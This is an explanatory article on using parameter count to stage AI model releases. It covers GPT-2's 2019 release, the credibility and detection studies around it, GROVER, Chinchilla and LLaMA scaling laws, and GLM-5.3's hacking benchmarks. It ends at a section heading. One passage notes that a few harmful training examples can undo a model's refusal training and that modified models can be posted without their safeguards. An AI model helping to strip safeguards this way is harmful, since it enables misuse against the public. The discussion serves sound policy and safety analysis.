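# Parameter count as a measure of capability in staged AI model releases

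## Parameters, staged release and what a stand-in for capability must do

Staged release means making an AI model, or a family of related models, available in steps, with time between them to gather evidence of risk. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes, the smallest first. Other developers have since adopted versions of the practice, and the stakes have grown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gap in capability between the best models that anyone can download and the best that companies keep to themselves has narrowed since January 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a framework with conditions for future releases, including limits on when it will open a model to download.

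Every staged release needs a rule for deciding which model belongs at which stage. Ideally the rule would be based on the harm a model could help someone do, but that is slow and difficult to measure, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. Developers and lawmakers therefore use a proxy, an easily known quantity that stands in for the one they can't easily measure. For its staged release in 2019, OpenAI used the parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's account of that release, explains that performance tends to improve with size and that OpenAI worried about misuse of the larger versions. This reasoning is mostly sound for models in the same family, but much weaker for models from different developers or different years.

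### Parameters, weights and copies

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, the model processes a huge amount of text, and its parameters are adjusted in small steps to improve its predictions. The file of finished parameters is called the model's weights. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the file is about 1.5 terabytes. An ordinary laptop can't run a model nearly that large, but the file can be copied as easily as any other large file.

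A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can train it further. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw when a hazard comes to light. OpenAI cannot patch or withdraw downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

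Safeguards are not reliable after the weights are released either. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid that training. One skilled team can remove a model's refusals and post the modified model for everyone else. The relevant measure for a release decision is therefore the most dangerous performance someone could get from the weights, which may be well above the model's performance on the day of release.

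A release rule based on model size has to specify whether it counts all parameters or only those active for each token, because many recent models do not use all their parameters at once. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that every token passes through, plus 100 experts of 2 billion parameters each, of which the router picks four. It has 210 billion total parameters but only 18 billion active ones (10 billion shared and 8 billion in the chosen experts). Compared with a dense model of 100 billion parameters, it is about twice as big by total count but less than a fifth as big by active count. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count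 determines most of the computation per token.

### What staging is for, and two ways to do it

Staged release is meant to give developers time for work between stages. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) lists monitoring for malicious use and research on potential harms, and expects serious research to take at least several weeks and sometimes years. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) add outside audits because, they argue, closed-door testing cannot replicate what independent researchers find. All of this assumes that the developer will delay or cancel the next stage if the evidence warrants it.

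Developers have staged releases by size and by access. Staging by size means publishing the smaller models in a family first, usually as full weights, and using what people do with them to judge the larger ones. Staging by access means gradually widening access to a single model, starting with a limited interface for selected partners, then a general interface for the public, then perhaps an interface that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and finally the weights.

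Staging by size and staging by access produce different evidence. A developer who stages by size learns about one model and must extrapolate to another, and cannot withdraw a model once it is released. Staging by access produces evidence about the model in question, and the developer can still close the interface if something goes wrong. However, this evidence does not show how the model will behave once people can alter it. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary testing, in which an evaluator types requests and reads answers, gives only a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour. Testers have to modify the model themselves to get closer to the upper limit.

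Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a recent example of staging by access. The company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe wider access and a public interface as the next steps, with the weights last. Closed models can also go through the early stages. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, and called the restriction temporary.

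Staging by access also has weaknesses. Stability AI began to release its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to Solaiman. Someone also has to choose who gets early access. Bommasani and colleagues feared favouritism if developers made that choice, and proposed a neutral "staged release board". In the GPT-5.6 case, by contrast, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman objected to the idea of the government picking the customers.

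The intervals have also become short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its largest weights. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on the same day, then published the weights eleven days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had no gap. Eleven days, or Z.ai's fourteen, leave little time for the kind of research Solaiman has in mind, so the decision depends more on what the developer already knew when it announced the model.

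### When a bigger model is a more capable one

A model with more parameters has more room to store facts and learn subtle patterns in text. If a developer trains two models on the same data, with the same recipe and in the same period, the larger one will nearly always be more capable. The case for ordering models by size depends on this same-recipe condition. The "recipe" covers everything apart from data and size: the model's design, the training method, and the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The condition includes the period because methods improve steadily, so two models from different years seldom share a recipe, even if their makers describe them in similar terms.

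The condition has exceptions even within a family. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, mention tasks on which larger models did worse, although further growth reversed the decline on some of them. Even where the condition holds, it only ranks models by capability, which does not settle whether any of them is dangerous.

Outside the family, four things can pull size and capability apart. One is the amount and quality of training data. Its amount enters into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, a good estimate is

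training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full rated speed, so this run would occupy a little over 300 of them for a week. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens takes the same amount of compute. Training compute therefore reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of data, but it does not reflect the quality of the data.

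Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues described it as a way to release smaller models that recover much of the teacher's performance. It is impossible to tell from the student's parameter count that it was trained this way.

Capability also depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning will often solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. GLM-5.3 has an effort setting with three levels, so the same weights, with the same parameter count, can perform at several levels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inference compute can change a model's risk profile without further training.

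Capability can also rise through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually uses only about 1% of the original compute. GLM-5.3 allows an unusually direct comparison because Z.ai built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes every gain to post-training. Staging by parameter count would have put both versions in the same stage. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can exploit security flaws, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours per task and GLM-5.3 solved 105. On ExploitBench, a similar test, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. These are Z.ai's own figures, and the company had reason to present its new model well, but presentation is unlikely to explain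 a more than threefold difference on ExploitGym. Z.ai also wrote that the model's cyber capability had developed faster than it expected.

### Five tests for a measure

Heim and Koessler list the features that make a quantity useful to regulators. It should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to circumvent, be available early, be open to outside checks, and rise with the cost of development, so that small firms escape the burden. A measure for release stages has somewhat different requirements. Its link to development cost matters less, and "tracking risk" combines several demands, some of which a measure can meet while failing others. Five tests cover what such a measure has to do.

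1. It orders models correctly. If the measure places one model above another, the higher one should be the more capable. Mistakes are costly in both directions, since a rating that is too low can put a dangerous model into circulation for good, and one that is too high keeps a harmless model from auditors and from speakers of languages that commercial providers neglect.

2. It holds across developers and dates. A company that stages its own family of models can manage with a measure that works inside that family. A law or an industry norm cannot, because it has to treat a model from Hangzhou and a model from San Francisco alike, and to do so again two years later.

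3. The developer can know it before release. Records of actual use and actual harm would be excellent evidence about risk, but for open weights they arrive after the only decision that counts. A measure available before training is better still, because the developer can then plan its precautions, though a release stage does not strictly require it.

4. It is hard to game. A developer that wants an early release, or wants to avoid scrutiny, should not be able to shift the number while leaving the model's abilities as they were. Outside verification helps here.

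5. It tracks the abilities that matter for misuse. A model can improve at summarising contracts without becoming any more useful to a criminal, and GLM-5.3 shows that the ability to attack software can jump between two versions of equal size. The relevant level is the one that a capable attacker could reach by modifying the model.

These demands conflict in practice. Heim and Koessler offer a first-pass rating of possible measures, and three of them show the pattern:

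| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes, even before training |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes, even before training |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Yes, but not before training |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers in 2024, who called their analysis preliminary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, ranking training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capability in rising order of both fidelity and cost. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among scientists on which measure a threshold should use or how much accuracy to give up for ease of measurement.

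Parameter count does very well on the third test, since a developer fixes it before training begins and anyone with the weights can check it. Its record on gaming is mixed. Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture of experts can raise the count without necessarily raising capability, and that pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) can lower it without necessarily reducing capability. There is some evidence that parameter count tracks the potential for misuse. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widened with scale. But they also expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying such models takes a lot of hardware and skill. If two models are equally capable, more people can run the smaller one, and a schedule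 that releases small models first would release it sooner.

The remaining requirements are that a stand-in ranks models correctly by capability and that the ranking still holds when the developer or date changes. Heim and Koessler's "low to medium" rating for parameter count assumes that all other variables stay fixed. That assumption is close to the same-recipe condition and is about the most favourable one possible for parameter count.

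## GPT-2 in 2019: four releases ordered by size

The four versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI released during 2019 nearly met the same-recipe condition, since they shared a design and training text and differed mainly in size. GPT-2 continues a text it is given. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had rated favourably. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, reported that the model wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water.

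OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the other weights, the training data and the training code.

### Four steps in nine months

OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. It planned to use findings on the smaller models in its decisions about the larger ones.

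Older accounts give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million, the figures OpenAI first announced. OpenAI later explained in the notes to its published code that these counts were wrong. The error is awkward because parameter count is attractive mainly for being easy to know, though the largest correction was about 6% and the order of the models did not change.

Even in May, OpenAI considered more than size. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one and substantially less risky than the largest. It also believed that many other groups could already train something similar, and wrote that this affected what it thought appropriate to release. Parameter count was thus a rough guide to both how capable a model was and how hard it would be for others to reproduce. The difficulty of reproduction matters for marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already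 available models and tools make possible, because withholding a model that others can easily build prevents little harm.

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with outside partners, eventually working with four universities and institutes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises the agreement. Partners could use the model only for approved internal research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript for safety review 30 days before submitting it. Because partners had access before the public, OpenAI had test results from the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself by November and did not have to extrapolate from the smaller ones when making the final release decision.

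### How convincing the text was at each size

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the studies that bear most directly on fake news. In an early one, each of the three largest models wrote 20 continuations of a New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable from each set. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion models, the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the real article's. One story from the 774-million model scored higher than both the real article and the stories from the 1.5-billion model. Picking the best outputs imitates what a propagandist would do, but it hides how often a model fails.

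Their later study, an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, how accurate and how clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to run from 1 to 10.

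| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to previous model | Mean credibility (1–10) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | not surveyed | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 | – |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| November | 1.5 billion | about 2 times | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Size correctly predicted the order of the three models' credibility scores, but not the gaps between them. The last two steps each roughly doubled the size of the model, but the first raised credibility by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. Adjusting for the slight difference between the two size increases changes little, with gains of about 0.58 and then 0.19 points per doubling. At the earlier rate, the largest model would have scored about 7.3, well above the 6.91 it received.

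These differences are small. Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, a range as wide as the index's, so one point on the index corresponds to one step on one question. A gain of 0.65 would result if about two in three readers raised one of their answers by one step, and a gain of 0.19 would result if about one in five did.

The study is a limited test of the effect of model size. All the stories began from the same sentence, so the results may not carry over to other subjects. Kreps and McCain also ran the surveys one model at a time, starting with the smallest. Their respondents were better educated than the US population, which may have made them harder to fool. Even so, none indicated in written comments that they thought a story had no human author, including one who had read about two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

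### The small second gain as a reason to release

OpenAI cited these scores when it released the largest model in November. It wrote that it was more inclined to publish the 1.5-billion-parameter model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. The argument concerns marginal risk, since anyone who wanted to generate fake news could already use the smaller model, which was public.

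In August, however, OpenAI had written that results from the same research partnership made it more cautious about releasing language models. One group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible 72% of the time, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI based its August argument on how convincing the text was, and its November argument on how much more convincing it had become since the previous release. Both are legitimate considerations, but a developer that considers only the increase can justify a long series of releases, each a small step beyond the last. Credibility rose by a total of 0.84 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

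The small difference between the two largest models was also not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed that it would be with more respondents. Averages may also be the wrong comparison, since someone running a disinformation campaign can discard the bad stories. Of the 200 readers assigned to each model, 38 gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model's story a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million-parameter model. That gap could also be due to chance, but it suggests that the larger model's advantage is greater among its best outputs than on average.

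OpenAI compared the two largest models for gender, racial and religious bias and found no statistically significant differences. It did find that the 1.5-billion-parameter model was more receptive to a non-Latin script than the smaller model was.

### Detection depended on sampling as well as size

OpenAI also measured how easily software could recognise GPT-2's output, on the reasoning that text is less useful for deception if platforms can filter it. Its simplest detector applied a standard statistical method to counts of words and word pairs to decide whether a passage came from GPT-2 or a web page. Half the passages came from web pages, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

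The result depended on the sampling method. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate sampling rule then picks one. Sampling at "temperature 1" uses the probabilities unchanged, so it sometimes picks an unlikely word. "Top-K 40" sampling picks only from the 40 most likely words.

| Sampling rule | Detector accuracy, 124 million parameters | Detector accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
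|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Top-K 40 | 97% | 93% |

The larger model's output was harder to detect under both sampling rules, which is consistent with the case for staging by size. But the sampling rule mattered at least as much. Making the model twelve times larger lowered detection accuracy by 14 points at temperature 1 and by 4 points with Top-K 40. Switching the largest model from Top-K 40 to temperature 1 lowered it by 19 points. The smallest model's output at temperature 1 was harder to detect than the largest model's with Top-K 40.

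The smallest model was not necessarily the more dangerous one. Sampling at temperature 1 produces some odd words, which people notice. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* cites work by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which human raters found Top-K text significantly harder to spot than text sampled at temperature 1. Software finds Top-K text easier to spot. Someone trying to deceive therefore has to choose a sampling rule based on whether people or filters are the main obstacle.

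Better sampling rules also appeared during the staged release. In nucleus sampling, which researchers developed after the February announcement, the model chooses each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a fixed share, such as 96%. The method works on weights that are already public, so anyone who had downloaded the 124-million-parameter model in February could use it by the autumn. The model's performance in practice could therefore improve without any change in its parameter count.

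For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning an existing language model, and reported about 95% accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The company did not consider this sufficient on its own. In August it had estimated that a working filter would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a 95% accurate detector is equally accurate on human and machine text, it will wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written articles.

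### Fine-tuning and the search for misuse

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested what a determined group could do with GPT-2. It fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, then generated about 50 texts from each copy and compared their vocabulary and topics. The texts differed fairly clearly by ideology, with occasional lapses. One text from the white supremacist model included several lines against Christianity before returning to its usual theme.

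The researchers also ran some of this text through an online detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It recognised unmodified GPT-2 text far more often than text from the fine-tuned copies, though the sample was small. It labelled almost all human writing correctly, so the researchers argued that even a few "machine" labels on posts from one network of accounts would give experts reason to suspect it.

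The Middlebury experiment compared fine-tuned models with unmodified ones rather than models of different sizes, so it measured the effect of fine-tuning, which a release schedule based on size leaves out. David Adelani and colleagues had a similar result with the smallest model, the 124-million-parameter version, which had been public since February. They fine-tuned it to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Withholding the larger models offered little protection against that kind of deception.

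Throughout the year OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. It also found a few explicit plans for misuse but no large-scale misuse, and in November it still reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did not disclose its exact methods, saying this would make its sources less reliable, so outsiders could not check how thorough the search was. It also acknowledged that state-backed groups, which were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, were the hardest to observe.

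The absence of visible misuse is therefore moderately good evidence that amateurs were not misusing a model, but weak evidence that professionals were not. It is also a poor guide to the next larger model, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent.

### Other developers adopt the sizes, and others replicate them

In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented GROVER, a model that generates and detects fake news articles. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes three versions, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The first two were the same size as the GPT-2 models that were public at the time. The team published the weights of the smaller versions and gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams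 in all. Rowan Zellers writes in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient, that OpenAI's staged release partly inspired this decision.

In July, the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced a text generator called HAIM but released only a version with 345 million parameters, which it described as "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". By matching its size to what was already public, AI21 treated parameter count as a measure of acceptable risk across different developers' systems, a much stronger use of it than OpenAI's ordering of its own four models.

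Model size and openness remained linked for some years. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed towards the open end of the range through 2022, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She gives caution about risk as one possible reason, but also points to the number of large companies able to build such models and keep them closed, so the pattern is not clear evidence of a safety norm.

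Meanwhile, withholding the full model was becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, in Munich, wrote about his replication in June. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published an account of theirs in August, saying in the title that they had replicated GPT-2 "because you can too". By then NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

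The cost was also modest. Zellers and colleagues reported spending $25,000 to train their largest model and $10,000 to collect the data. In his essay, Zellers argued that a serious adversary would train a bigger model instead of waiting for his team's weights, and that keeping generators private would mainly hamper defenders. His team had some evidence for the second claim, since GROVER detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. OpenAI accepted that release helps defenders but replied that it also enables misuse and that defences can fail. The Middlebury results on fine-tuned text support that reply.

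When OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, others had already released larger ones, so its last delay gave limited protection. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. For gpt-oss, a much later open release, the company relied on direct tests of dangerous capability.

### Why size was a reasonable measure in 2019

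OpenAI had good grounds for ordering the GPT-2 releases by size. The models differed in little else, and in tests their text became more credible with each measured increase in size. The largest model's text was also harder to detect as machine-generated than the smallest model's.

The same pattern appears in a second model family, GROVER. Zellers and colleagues tested eight detectors on articles from each of their three models, and every detector did worse as the generator grew. The best detector identified 99.8% of cases correctly when the smallest model had written the fake articles, 98.7% for the middle model and 91.6% for the largest. The steps were again uneven, with most of the drop between the middle model and the largest.

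GROVER predicted news text better than GPT-2 models of the same size. Zellers and colleagues tested both families on articles from April 2019 using perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. At both 124 million and 355 million parameters, GROVER's perplexity was more than 5 points below that of the GPT-2 model of the same size and design. That is a large difference, given that the largest GROVER reached 8.7 when it also had the headline, date and other details of the article.

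Zellers and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the gap. They had trained GROVER on 120 gigabytes of news, while GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web pages, from blogs to computer code. The test favoured GROVER because it specialised in news, but fake news was also the misuse OpenAI had expressed the most public concern about. In another experiment, the largest GROVER rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, and readers' average trust in them rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

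OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* acknowledges that GROVER generates believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, but adds that GPT-2's broader training could make it easier to misuse in other ways. It calls comparing the misuse potential of two such models an unsolved problem, especially when fine-tuning is considered. AI21 had nevertheless cited GROVER and GPT-2 together when choosing its release size, as if the two were interchangeable at 345 million parameters.

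## Chinchilla, LLaMA and phi: more and better training data in fewer parameters

GROVER's lead over GPT-2 models of the same size suggested that training data could matter as much as parameters. For the next few years, though, most developers of large language models focused mainly on size, and they had evidence for doing so. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how loss depended on model size, training data and training compute.

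Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along smooth, predictable curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Doubling the parameters, with plenty of text to train on, lowered the loss by about 5%.

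They also estimated how to divide additional training compute between a larger model and more text. The best model size grew roughly as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times as large, but trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same amount, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. As long as every large model trained on about 300 billion tokens, parameter count was also a fair guide to training compute.

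### Chinchilla against Gopher

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that these models were much too big for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the loss was lowest at a middle size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text.

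As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grew at about the same rate, so a model twice as large needed twice as many tokens. The team got nearly the same result from a separate analysis of whole training curves, and from repeating the experiment on a different web text dataset and on computer code. The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on 1.1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5.

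Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues followed one schedule for all their runs and used the loss partway through a run to estimate the final loss of a shorter one. Those estimates were too high because the learning rate was still higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned to be short. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

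From the experiments, the team estimated that the best model size for Gopher's training budget was 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test this at a larger scale, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would get 25%, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It was ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores. Staging releases by parameter count would have meant releasing Chinchilla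 first, on the assumption that it was the least capable of these models.

Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher may have come from its slightly different mix of training text, better training algorithm and modified way of splitting text into tokens. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include passages from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to exams such as MMLU than to tests of how well the model predicted existing documents.

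### The loss formula, worked for GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their training runs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it predicts a loss of

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. A/N^α, the size term, is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the additional loss from training on limited text. Both terms shrink slowly. Ten times as many parameters cuts the size term by 54%, and ten times as many tokens cuts the data term by 48%. Reducing a term that is already small barely lowers the total loss.

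Meta's LLaMA models, released a year later, are a good test of the formula. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, trained entirely on publicly available text. LLaMA-13B was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(13 × 10⁹)^0.34, or about 0.148, and its data term is 410.7/(10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.179. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 2.02.

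| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.148 | 0.179 | 2.02 |

GPT-3 has more than thirteen times as many parameters as LLaMA-13B, but the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 2.02 for LLaMA-13B, or perplexities of 7.4 and 7.5. GPT-3's data term is four times its size term, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. LLaMA-13B also used about a quarter as much training compute, roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP compared with 3 × 10²³.

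These are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, and neither GPT-3 nor LLaMA-13B was. Touvron and colleagues' test results, in per cent, are a more direct comparison:

| Test | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 78.1 | 60.5 |
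| RACE-high (high-school reading exams) | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, no examples given) | 20.1 | 14.6 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 46.9 | 43.9 |

The formula gives GPT-3 a very slight advantage, but LLaMA-13B did better on most of the tests. This is probably partly because Meta had three more years of improvements in model design to use. The choice of training text likely helped too, and the formula ignores it because it only counts tokens.

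Two other pairs of models show how much the formula can miss. Gopher and GPT-3 have almost the same predicted loss, but Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. LLaMA-65B and Chinchilla are close in size and were both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but LLaMA-65B scored higher on HellaSwag (84.2% to 80.8%) and lower on MMLU (63.4% to 67.5%). Touvron and colleagues suggest that books explain both MMLU gaps, though they did not test this. Their training text included 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind had up to 2 terabytes of books.

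### The 2024 correction to the constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit. They did not have the underlying data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted the resulting 240 usable training runs badly.

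One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The other was that their fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. Their reported uncertainty ranges were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, LLaMA-13B's predicted loss is 2.05 and GPT-3's is 2.01. The gap grows from about 0.015 to 0.040, which is still small. Under the original constants, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 18 billion parameters to match GPT-3's predicted loss. Under the corrected ones, it would need about 33 billion, still less than a fifth of GPT-3's size.

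The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20, which removes the contradiction. However, for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

Researchers have continued to revise the formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula. On one set of training runs, both this formula and Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted well overall, but the modified one's errors in predicting the loss of larger models were about a third as large. Parameter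 count alone is still not a reliable measure across developers, because every version of the formula also depends on how much text the model was trained on.

### Why developers train small models for longer

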